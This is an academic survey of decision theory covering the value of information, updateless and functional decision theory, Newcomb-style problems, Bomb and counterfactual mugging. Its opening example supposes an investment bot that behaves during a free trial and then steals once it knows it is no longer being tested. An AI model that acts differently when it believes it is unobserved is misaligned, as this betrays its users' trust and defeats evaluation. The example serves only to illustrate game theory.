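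With two players, memory can hurt even when both play well. In the main example of Berker and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to use an investment bot called Bobble, which begins with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends. If it behaves, it gains control of her money and can invest it honestly or steal it. Suppose, for illustration, that Bobble gets 0 if it cheats in the trial, 2 if it behaves throughout and 3 if it steals the money. A Bobble that cannot tell whether the trial is over, and behaves with probability *p* each time, expects 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*². This is highest at *p* = 1, so it always behaves and Alice can trust it. A Bobble with a memory would behave in the trial and then steal. Alice foresees this and decides not to use it, so both lose the gains from the investment.

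Alice has to know that Bobble forgets. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) builds this condition into its model with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and that everyone can see a player take. In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay without checking the list, but has no need to pay after reading it. The spy can safely show the list if the buyer takes a pill that will erase the names unless the buyer pays. Schlegel and Sun note that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, and that software could keep a hidden copy unless secure hardware prevented it.

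If Bobble remembered everything but Alice could tell that it followed a policy of behaving throughout, she would trust it as much as if she knew it had a gap in its memory.

### Good's theorem

An agent with a sound memory might still prefer not to learn something. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem that seems to rule this out when the information is free. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, summarise it as the advice to look before you leap if looking costs nothing. Let *p* range over the possible results of an observation. The theorem is then:

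the sum, over every *p*, of P(*p*) × (expected utility of the best act given *p*) ≥ expected utility of the best act chosen without looking

This holds because, for each result *p*, the best act given *p* is at least as good as the act the agent would choose without looking, so the weighted sum is at least as good too.

Suppose someone can bet $1 at even odds on a horse. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. The horse wins 80% of the time when the tipster forecasts a win and 30% of the time when the tipster forecasts a loss, so its overall chance is 55%. Betting without the tip gains an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = $0.10. Someone who hears the tip bets only if it forecasts a win, and gains an average of 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = $0.30. The tip may be wrong on a given day, but hearing it raises the average gain by $0.20.

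Good's proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility, updates by conditioning and knows that it will still do both after looking.
- The observation has a fixed list of possible results, exactly one of which is true, and the agent learns exactly which.
- Looking is free and does not affect anything on which the success of the agent's acts depends.
- The probability of each state of the world is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

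Ahmed and Salow attack the first two. Against the second, they describe a clock with a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, so they give an even number a probability of 2/3. Offered a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even, they buy it and lose. If the hand points to an even number, they lose a matching bet on odd. Before looking, when odd and even seem equally likely, they would decline both bets, so they can foresee that they will lose 60 cents if they look, even though looking is free. The possible results overlap, and a person who learns "52, 53 or 54" does not know that this is exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is disputable, but say that a truism should not depend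 on rejecting it.

Their other example uses the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble offering $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89% and nothing otherwise. The two choices differ only in what both options pay in the same 89% of cases. Someone who learned that none of those cases had occurred would have to rank the options the same way in both choices. So in at least one choice, they can expect that finding this out might lead them to take an option they now reject. Expected utility theory forbids this pair of preferences, so people who accept the theory will not be persuaded by the example. Brian Skyrms extended Good's result in 1990 to learning that does not end in certainty about any proposition, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends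 it to evidence that shifts the odds without settling the matter.

Predictors cause a different failure. Suppose an agent would take one box without looking, with a 99% chance that the large box is full, for an expected $990,000. If the agent looks, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever it sees. With the same 99%, the value of looking under Good's formula is 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But a predictor who foresees that the agent will look and take both boxes fills the large one only 1% of the time, so the agent can expect only $11,000. The last assumption in the list, that choosing a better act after each result doesn't change the probabilities of the results, is false here because the predictor responds to how the agent will choose.

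### Paying not to look

An EDT agent can foresee this and may pay to stay ignorant. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case called Optional Newcomb. The large box is closed, and the experimenters will reveal its contents unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take, and has filled the large box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. An EDT agent pays because it knows that it will take both boxes if it sees inside and only the large one if it does not.

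If the predictor is 99% accurate, the EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, because it expects $990,000 if it stays ignorant and $11,000 if it looks. That limit depends on what the predictor forecasts. The table gives the agent's expected payoffs before any fee under three forecasting rules, assuming that the agent knows how it would act in each situation it does not reach.

| The predictor forecasts what the agent would take | If it looks | If it does not look | Most it would pay |
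|---|---|---|---|
| in the end, whether or not it has looked | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 not to look |
| on seeing the large box full (version A) | $11,000 | $11,000 | nothing |
| with the large box closed | $991,000 | $990,000 | $1,000 to look |

Under the version A rule, the agent gains nothing by closing its eyes. The predictor still predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so the large box is probably empty. Taking one box blind would be no evidence that the large box is full, so the agent takes both. The amnesiac does much better against the same predictor because the forecast covers what it does after seeing the full box and forgetting it. Under the last rule, the agent would take one box if the large one stayed closed, so the predictor has probably filled it. The agent can then look and take both.

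A CDT agent would pay nothing under any of these rules, because it takes both boxes whether or not it looks and treats their contents as fixed when deciding whether to look.

EDT also gives agents a reason to avoid reading their mail. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays when the letter arrives, which adds $900 to its expected costs if the chance of termites is 10%. Before any letter came, it would therefore spend up to $900 to have its mail burned unread. A negotiator might similarly want to avoid finding out what a rival has committed to.

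Isaacs and Levinstein think another case is worse for EDT than Optional Newcomb. They find the fee in Optional Newcomb easier to excuse because it protects the agent from a later choice that it already regards as a mistake. In the other case, John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will release him if it landed heads or torture him if tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is green with probability 90% after heads and red with probability 90% after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would decide the same way each time he saw red.

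If John does not pay, torture is 90% likely given the red light. If he does pay, he may be in the second round looking at a light he has already rigged, so red is weaker evidence and the probability of torture falls to between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should pay, even though the coin has landed and he has no further decision to protect. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their reasoning depends on a disputed view of evidence after memory loss. On a rival view, John learns from seeing red only that at least one of the lights is red, and paying does not lower his estimate of the probability of torture.

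Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice with a principle they call Conditionality, under which an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent need not learn the answer, since it could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is biased and another if it is not. Doing the same thing whatever the answer also counts as depending on it, so the agent keeps all its old options and gains new ones. In the transparent problem these options are the four policies, two of which ignore the contents of the box. An agent that can choose among all four does at least as well as one restricted to those two, which is why setting a fact aside beats forgetting it.

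That argument applies to predictors only if they treat an agent who ignores what it sees like one who never looked. Version A with optional looking does not meet this condition. An updateless agent would keep the policy of taking only the large box if it saw that the box was full, so the predictor would probably fill it. The agent would then take both boxes without looking inside the large one, for an expected $991,000. This is $990 more than it can expect if it looks, so even an updateless agent would pay a little to avoid looking.

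### Binding oneself instead

An agent that distrusts its later choice can try to commit itself in advance. Isaacs and Levinstein note that an EDT agent in Optional Newcomb would rather commit to one-boxing than pay for ignorance, but the case does not give it that option.

Suppose that in version A the agent can leave a deposit of $1,001, which it forfeits if it sees that the large box is full and takes both boxes. When the large box is full, taking both is then worth $999,999 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000. Agents who follow CDT or EDT will therefore take only the large box when it is full, but can still take both when it is empty. If the predictor knows about the deposit, they can expect $990,010, like an updateless agent. Under a cruder contract, they would forfeit the deposit whenever they took both boxes, so they would also leave the $1,000 when the large box was empty.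 They would then expect $990,000, the same as the amnesiac.

The better contract is worth up to $979,010 to them, but only if they sign in time. As in Newcomb's original problem, a CDT agent has reason to bind itself only before the predictor examines it. An EDT agent will still sign after the predictor has gone, as long as it has not seen the contents, because signing is evidence that the predictor foresaw that it would sign. Once it has seen a full box, it too has no reason to sign. Both kinds of agent also need to know what problem they will face and to find someone who will enforce the contract. An updateless agent needs none of this. *Cohesive decision theory*, which Isaacs and Levinstein credit to Christopher Meacham, also requires no contract. An agent following it does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made a prediction.

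Binding matters for Good's theorem too. Patrick Maher argued in 1990 that even a CDT agent may decline free evidence if it expects to treat one of its own acts as evidence and change a later choice because of it, but that this cannot happen if the agent controls its later choices. A case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* shows how an agent's later choices can change what CDT recommends now. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if a reliable predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

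A CDT agent knows it will bet on the predictor. If it is confident the predictor forecast one-boxing, it expects $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking both, so it takes one. Yet if the forecast was one-boxing, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would have paid $175. Ahmed counts this against CDT, because its followers knowingly choose a pair of options that is worse than another pair.

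*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* replies that the agent can never choose the better pair of actions. When choosing boxes, it controls only that choice, and it should treat its later bet like another person's act. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can each make the best choice available and still end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On this view, a real contract is worth buying because it gives the agent control over what it does later. A contract the agent would have signed but didn't gives it no such control, and so no reason to leave $1,000 behind.

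## Arguments for and against ignoring what one knows

Advocates of updateless choice think that an agent has reason to leave the $1,000 behind even if it never signed a contract. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the prior.
2. The rational act is the one that the best policy prescribes for the situation the agent is in.
3. Therefore, an observation shows the agent which part of its policy applies, but should not change how it ranks the policies.

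Most opponents deny that the rational act is whatever the best policy prescribes. One can also dispute the claim about which policy is best.

### Which policy is best

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that the prior is a sensible standard. He imagines choosing between an avocado and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice according to the prior, but that he should obviously have the hummus.

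Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to UDT, replied in a comment on the critique that this argument compares acts when it should compare policies. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance of preferring avocado, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever tasted better has an expected value of 1. The second policy is therefore better by the prior, and it tells an agent who liked hummus more to choose hummus, just as updating would.

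Another of MacAskill's objections is harder to answer. He points out that the decision theory a parent would want their child to follow depends on what the parent knows. A parent who doesn't know what is in Newcomb's boxes would hope that the child one-boxes, but a parent who knows, when the child does not, would hope that the child takes both.

An agent can also rank its policies by what it knows now. In counterfactual mugging, once the agent knows the coin has landed heads, this ranking puts refusing above paying. Anyone who still ranks paying higher has already ignored the coin's result, so the argument for paying assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Its opponents can accept the weaker claim that the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior was the best one to adopt before the agent had observed anything, and still ask why that gives the agent a reason to follow it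 now.

### From the best policy to the rational act

One possible answer is that if it is rational to commit oneself to something in advance, it is rational to behave as if one had. Barnett rejects this principle as it stands, using an example based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets a $100 discount, but the agent can't remember whether she did. If she gives a probability of *p* to having preregistered, joining is worth:

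*p* × $50 + (1 − *p*) × (−$50) = $100*p* − $50

The best plan last year was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. But if she never preregistered, she loses $50 by joining now, even though the best plan included joining. She should join only if *p* is at least 1/2, and Barnett says that his policy-based theory can give the same answer. An agent therefore can't assume that it carried out the earlier steps of the best plan. This doesn't count against paying in counterfactual mugging, because that case has no earlier steps.

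A more direct objection is that only the actual world matters. On this view, the million dollars should not count after heads, because it belongs to a possibility that the agent knows did not come about. Barnett illustrates the objection with a line from Tolkien, in which Gandalf tells Frodo that they have only to decide "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood (2011), in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, builds a decision theory on a related idea. Bassett (2015), in *A critique of benchmark theory*, states the principle behind that theory, which is that an agent should judge an act in a given state of the world only against the other acts in that state.

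*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* explains that Wedgwood's theory scores an act in each state by subtracting the average utility of the available acts from the act's own utility. The agent then weights these scores by the probability of each state, given the act. In Newcomb's problem, the average when the large box is full is $1,000,500, so taking both boxes scores +$500 and taking one scores −$500. The scores are the same when the large box is empty. The agent therefore takes both boxes, however strongly one-boxing suggests that the large box is full.

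Wedgwood's principle does not by itself rule out paying in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the states are heads and tails, and the forecast counts as an effect of the agent's policy, as Barnett proposes. Paying scores −$2.50 in the heads state and +$500,000 in the tails state. An agent that has not seen the coin can compare policies one state at a time, as the principle requires, and still decide to pay. After seeing heads it refuses, but only because it now gives tails a probability of zero. The objection therefore also needs the claim that a state the agent knows to be false should have no weight, which advocates of UDT deny.

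Barnett sides with them and would pay, but he admits he sees "no compelling argument" for doing so in counterfactual mugging itself. He draws his support from Parfit's hitchhiker, where he argues that promising to pay and keeping the promise makes the agent's life go best. His theory allows the agent to do this without any device to bind it, which he counts in the theory's favour.

The two cases differ in what the agent has already gained by the time it has to pay:

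| Situation | Cost of following the policy now | What the agent already has because of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | $1,000 | rescue from the desert |
| Version A, on seeing a full box | $1,000 | a million dollars within reach |
| Version B, on seeing an empty box | $1,000 | nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | $5 | nothing |

An agent could adopt the rule of following the best policy only where it has already gained from being the kind of agent that follows it. It would pay the driver but refuse to pay after heads in counterfactual mugging. Calculated from the prior, this rule has an expected cost of $499,997.50 in counterfactual mugging, but an argument based only on the hitchhiker gives the agent no reason to care about that loss. Barnett's argument therefore supports ignoring some observations, but not all of them.

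### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known counterexample, Bomb, is like the cases in the last two rows of that table, except that the agent loses its life. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death.

A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict whether it would take the Left box or the Right box. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. Her failure rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. It is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

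Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Given what the agent sees, Left costs *D* and Right costs $100, so CDT and EDT recommend Right. Now compare the policies by the prior, assuming that the agent takes Left for free whenever there is no bomb in it:

taking Left on seeing the bomb: expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × *D*

taking Right on seeing the bomb: expected cost of (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, which is almost exactly $100

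If burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar. Taking Right is the better policy only if burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. If it is less bad than that, FDT and UDT recommend taking Left, the box with the bomb in it.

This verdict depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If she were right 99% of the time, as in the earlier problems, and death were as bad as losing $1,000,000, taking Left would cost $10,000 in expectation and taking Right would cost $99, so every theory would recommend Right.

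The verdict also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill does not specify. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, UDT recommends Right to an agent that does see one. The forecast then does not depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, just as the forecast in version A does not depend on how it responds to an empty box. Bomb is a problem for UDT only if the simulated agent saw a bomb, in which case it resembles version B.

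MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of such things, but MacAskill says a similar principle would cover near-certainty. An agent violates the principle if it takes Left, pays after heads, or pays the driver in the city.

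Defenders of FDT can use the hitchhiker case against Guaranteed Payoffs, since many people think that the agent should pay the driver. The principle also rules out a more ordinary bargain. Suppose someone offers to bet $2 against an agent's $1 on a fair coin. Nobody can enforce the bet, but the other party can tell who would pay after losing and will pay only those people. Someone who would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, while someone who would not pay neither gains nor loses anything. But an agent that has lost is certain that it will have more money if it keeps its dollar, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells it not to pay. An agent that always follows the principle can therefore never collect the $2.

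These examples make Guaranteed Payoffs less obvious than it first seems, but they involve small losses. Someone can reject the principle because of them and still think that nobody should burn to death to save $100.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT's verdict in Bomb by arguing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, so the agent should not imagine its procedure returning a different answer while the forecast stays the same. That explains how FDT arrives at Left. But the agent can see the bomb and has read the note, so if it takes Left, the forecast was wrong and the agent dies. MacAskill objects that FDT lets the agent evaluate Left by imagining that the bomb isn't there.

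In a comment, Demski argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents end up in it. MacAskill does this for Bomb by stating how often the predictor fails, and given those odds, Left is the best response. If 10²⁴ agents who would take Left played the game, about one would see a bomb and burn, and the rest would each save $100. This would be a good reason to build such agents, or to become one before the prediction, but the agent that burns gets none of the money the others save.

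### Which agents do better

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the claim, often made by advocates of FDT, that its followers get more of what they want. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim has already received the threat and can't change that.

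The error rate matters here too. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. If the blackmailer were right 99% of the time, people who would refuse would lose $10,000 on average, and people who would pay would lose $0.99.

Schwarz distinguishes two ways of measuring success. The first compares agents who face the same choice. CDT agents do better by this measure, because they lose $1 where FDT agents are ruined, and they collect an extra $1,000 whether they see a full box or an empty one. The second takes into account how often each kind of agent faces each choice, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. FDT agents often do better by this measure, because they receive fewer threats and see more full boxes. Schwarz prefers to compare theories over a wide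 range of problems, however those problems came about, but concedes that he can't prove this is the right test. He also doesn't think either side can prove its verdict on blackmail from premises that the other accepts.

Even the engineer would not always choose FDT, because someone might punish agents for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming superiority only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the problem and not on the theory behind it. MacAskill objects that they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz adds that a CDT agent would call the original Newcomb problem unfair too, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control.

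Schwarz also describes a case where ignoring a known fact seems to make an agent's life worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a life without children is worth 100 to the man, a life with them 40 and never existing 0, and that if FDT recommended not having children, there is an 80% chance that he would not exist. FDT gives having children a value of 40 and not having them a value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so he has them. A CDT agent with the same father takes his own existence as given, has no children and gets 100.

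An agent can sometimes get the benefits of FDT by having different desires. Schwarz points out that a proud person who would rather be ruined than submit has good reason to refuse a blackmailer, even under CDT. Blackmailers who know this will leave such a person alone. If Schwarz were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

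### Acts and policies

MacAskill suggests that FDT and its rivals are "not playing the same game". CDT and EDT assess acts, whereas the case for FDT mostly concerns which procedure is best for an agent to have. He compares this to chess, where checkmate is the standard for winning, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

He therefore proposes applying a single standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might assess. Under his preferred version, which he calls Global CDT, refusing to pay the driver is the right act, but someone who pays is the right kind of person to be. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* separates acts from character more firmly, saying that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. A reader objected that this wins the argument by definition.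 *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations of theories like FDT but justifies them differently, as something like cooperation with one's past self.

Sometimes the disagreement seems to be about words. Barnett discusses a story that Parfit credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that no threat or torture can influence him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational but that the man's acts under its influence are irrational. Barnett says that those acts are rational too, because they belong to the best policy. They agree that the man should take the drug, and once he has taken it there is nothing left to advise him about.

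An agent that has seen the coin land heads still has to decide whether to hand over $5. According to global CDT, refusing is the right act, but a payer is the right kind of agent to be. A reliable predictor would have foreseen a refusal and given the agent nothing if the coin had landed tails. The two judgements may concern different questions, but an agent that accepts both has to act against one of them, because a payer is an agent that pays in this situation.

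### Decision problems as tests

Demski extends his point about how agents get into problems into an argument against treating the two questions as separate. On the usual view, a decision problem consists of an agent's beliefs and desires at one moment and the acts open to it. Demski calls this a *decision-point* and thinks it leaves out how the agent could have got there. He defines a decision problem as a test that takes a decision procedure as input. The test presents the procedure with one or more decision-points and uses its answers to produce an outcome with some utility. The test can't inspect the procedure's code, but the outcome can depend on what the procedure would do in situations that never arise.

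Version A fits this definition easily. The procedure first states what it would take on seeing a full box, and the boxes are set up according to its answer, with an error in 1% of games. The procedure is then shown the real contents and chooses.

The chewing-gum problem fits less well. The agent believes people who chew are much more likely to have the dangerous gene than people who abstain. But if everyone who faces the problem follows CDT, they all chew, and their choices reveal nothing about who has the gene. Followers of CDT who know this can't believe the figures apply to people like them. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a procedure by its answer to a problem that gives the agent false beliefs. He calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs of an agent using it match what happens when such agents face the problem, and he considers two versions of this requirement.

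**Observation calibration** requires, roughly, that the agent's beliefs after an observation match the outcomes in which that observation is true. In version A, an agent that sees a full box is certain that the box is full, and it is right in every outcome where it really sees one. This version of calibration allows false observations, so the predictor may also ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box when the box will be empty.

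**Subjective-state calibration** requires the agent's beliefs to be right across all the occasions in the test, real or hypothetical, when it is consulted in the same state of mind. Suppose that in each of 100 games the predictor consults the procedure once about a hypothetical box that appears full. If the procedure would take both boxes, it also sees a real full box in about one game, so about 1 of 101 occasions is real. If it would take only the large box, it sees a real full box in about 99 games, so about 99 of 199 occasions are real. To be calibrated in this sense, the agent must conclude only that the box appears full and allow for the chance that it is inside the predictor's hypothetical.

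An agent with beliefs of the second kind may have reason to take one box without ignoring any observation, because its choice might be the one that determines the forecast. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general. If we compare procedures by their average results on observation-calibrated problems, one-boxing wins in the transparent problem and paying wins in counterfactual mugging. Demski concludes that the two sides are not just answering different questions.

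That conclusion depends on using the average over the whole test as the score, which is close to the engineer's measure that Schwarz rejects. Demski's definition does show when a counterexample to a theory is misplaced. If the predictor in Bomb never erred, an agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb could never face one, so it would be unfair to count the agent's death against the theory it follows. The objection stands because MacAskill's predictor does err, so the agent can face a bomb.

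Demski accepts that his approach has drawbacks. UDT needs a prior, which a test of this kind does not supply, whereas CDT and EDT need only what is in the decision-point. Real agents are not always calibrated, either. Demski reads the philosopher David Lewis, a founder of CDT, as wanting a theory that can also advise people who are somewhat mistaken about themselves. He replies that no designer would put such mistakes into an agent on purpose, but he agrees that a fuller account would have to explain how agents learn.

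### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski also argues from what it is to be an agent. The parts of a shark, such as its skin and heart, mostly serve common purposes. Similarly, he thinks, many decisions belong to one agent because they work together, so good advice should not set them against each other. CDT and EDT can do that. In version A, an agent following either theory would leave a deposit of $1,001 to stop itself from taking both boxes later.

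On one definition, an agent's decisions conflict if some other set of decisions would be better from the standpoint of at least one decision point and no worse from any other. This test does not settle whether to pay in counterfactual mugging. Paying is better from the agent's standpoint before the coin toss, but after heads it is worse by $5 if the agent then cares only about money in the world where the coin landed heads. So whether refusing is a conflict depends on what the agent cares about at each point.

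*Geometric UDT*, another essay by Demski, offers a rule for such cases by combining UDT with the Nash bargaining solution. In Nash's theory, bargainers agree on the arrangement with the largest product of gains over what each would get without an agreement. Demski's agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as the parties to a bargain. Under each hypothesis, it calculates how much better or worse each policy would do than updating as usual. It then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains.

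In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates refuses to pay and gets nothing, so gains are measured from zero. If the agent does not split its prior into separate hypotheses, paying has an expected gain of $499,997.50, so the agent pays, as under ordinary UDT. If it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, paying gains $1,000,000 under tails but loses $5 under heads. A bargain between the hypotheses cannot leave either one worse off than having no agreement, so the agent refuses.

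Demski interprets this division as uncertainty about what the agent might care about, which he calls *moral uncertainty*. An agent that wants money only in the real world can treat the result of the toss as part of that uncertainty. If the agent divides its prior more finely, a policy must avoid doing harm under more hypotheses, and the agent will more often act as if it had updated. Demski describes complete updating as the extreme in which every fact is a moral fact, and complete updatelessness as the extreme in which the agent has no moral uncertainty. He once writes "updateful" for both extremes, but his conclusion shows this is a slip.

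Under the product rule, however, an agent may not update completely even when its hypotheses are divided as finely as possible. Suppose a second predictor reverses the offer on the same coin, asking for $5 after tails and giving $1,000,000 after heads to an agent that would have paid after tails. An agent that updates refuses both requests and gets nothing. An agent that would pay both predictors gains $999,995 whichever way the coin lands, so Geometric UDT recommends paying even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses.

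The rule can also give either answer in Bomb, depending on how the agent divides its prior. With an undivided prior, the agent takes Left for any *D* below about $10²⁶. If it separates the hypothesis that the predictor erred from the hypothesis that she did not, the policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb gains $100 if she was right but loses *D* if she erred, so the agent keeps to Right. Demski has not fully worked out this picture, and the product rule does not determine how finely an agent should divide its prior. If the division depends on what the agent cares about, two agents with the same evidence and prior could respond differently to the bomb without either making a mistake.

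## Knowing one's own choice, and not knowing whether one is simulated

So far, a full box has mattered because of the money in it. If the predictor never errs, a full box also tells the agent what it is about to do. In version A of the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent that sees a full box can infer that it will leave the $1,000 behind. These four statements cannot all be true:

- The agent sees that the large box is full.
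- The box is full only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.
- The predictor never errs.
- The agent takes both boxes.

It then seems pointless to ask what the agent should do, since only one act fits the description. EDT's formula divides by zero here for the same reason. In version B, an empty box reveals the agent's choice.

Causal theorists don't think this makes the question trivial. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defends CDT in cases where an agent has reliable news about the result of its own future choice. In one case, Santa has left a toy for one of two sisters and a lump of coal for the other. One sister has a decorative sticker that she can put on either parcel, and an oracle tells her that the parcel with the sticker will contain the toy. CDT is indifferent about where she puts the sticker, though it may be tempting to put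 it on her own parcel. Gallow imagines her choice as independent of whatever led to it, while the toy stays where Santa put it, so the sticker makes no difference to who gets the toy.

An agent looking at a full box can reason in the same way. It imagines taking both boxes while the million stays where it is, and expects $1,001,000. In the world it imagines, a perfect predictor has made a mistake. A causal theorist accepts this, because the agent imagines that world only to work out what the act would cause.

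### Erasing what gives the choice away

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, thinks that agents should compare worlds that could have existed. He calls the causal theorist's imagined worlds *decision counterfactuals* and objects that they are inconsistent, because the agent is the kind that takes one box until the moment of choice, and then it inexplicably takes two. He contrasts these with *raw counterfactuals*, which we construct by altering a causal model of the actual world so that it remains consistent. This may mean giving the agent a different past.

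Leong accepts decision counterfactuals as a useful approximation, since working out a different past in full would take a lot of effort and usually not change the answer. The approximation fails when a different past would alter something that affects the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, a different choice requires a different earlier self, and the predictor examined that earlier self.

FDT comes closer to what Leong wants because it changes the forecast along with the act. But an agent using FDT still has to suppose that a procedure returns an answer it doesn't return. Leong would replace the procedure with a similar one that does return that answer, and make the same replacement wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. He leaves open how similar the new procedure has to be.

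In the opaque problem, the agent's knowledge is consistent with two raw counterfactuals: it takes only the large box and gets $1,000,000, or it takes both and gets $1,000. Leong's rule selects the act in the better counterfactual, so the agent takes one box. In version A with a perfect predictor, an agent that has seen a full box has only one raw counterfactual left and nothing to compare it with. Leong therefore erases what the agent knows about its own decision, along with the sight of the full box, from which it could infer that decision. He sometimes calls this forgetting, but the agent keeps its memories and in effect sets these facts aside.

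Three cases are then consistent:

| What the agent sees | What it takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| full box | large box only | $1,000,000 |
| empty box | both | $1,000 |
| empty box | large box only | $0 |

The agent does best if it sees a full box and takes only that one, so Leong recommends one-boxing. He notes that this comparison changes whose payoff counts, from an agent with a million dollars in front of it to whoever reaches the end of the game, whatever they saw on the way. Someone who thinks only the agent facing the full box matters can reject this change.

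Leong's proposal suggests setting aside only the facts that reveal the agent's choice, which is a much narrower test than UDT's. If the predictor in version A errs even once in a billion games, a full box no longer settles what the agent will do. Both acts then fit what it knows, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. In counterfactual mugging, the fact that the coin landed heads does not reveal whether the agent will pay, so the agent keeps that fact and refuses. In XOR blackmail, an agent that gets the letter either pays and has no termites or refuses and has them. The first case is better, so an agent that applied the rule as it stands would pay, as EDT recommends. UDT gives the opposite answer in all three cases. To match it, Leong would need a further reason for erasing facts.

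### How much to erase

An agent can also erase too much. Leong adds a second offer to the transparent problem. An agent that takes only the large box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both boxes then chooses between nothing and $10 million. With a perfect predictor, the totals are:

| | Takes the smaller second sum | Takes the larger second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
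| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |

An agent that knows it always takes the larger sum can see that two-boxing is better by $8,999,000. An agent that has erased everything about how it makes decisions can't work out what two-boxing is worth, because some of the two-boxers it imagines leave with $1,000 and others with more than $10 million. If it assumed that fewer than about one in ten of them would accept the $10 million, it would wrongly prefer to take one box.

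Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all three choices: which boxes to take, what to accept after taking one, and what to accept after taking both. That gives eight policies, each with a definite payoff. The best is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. The agent no longer needs to know that it maximizes utility, because each policy already specifies what the agent will choose later.

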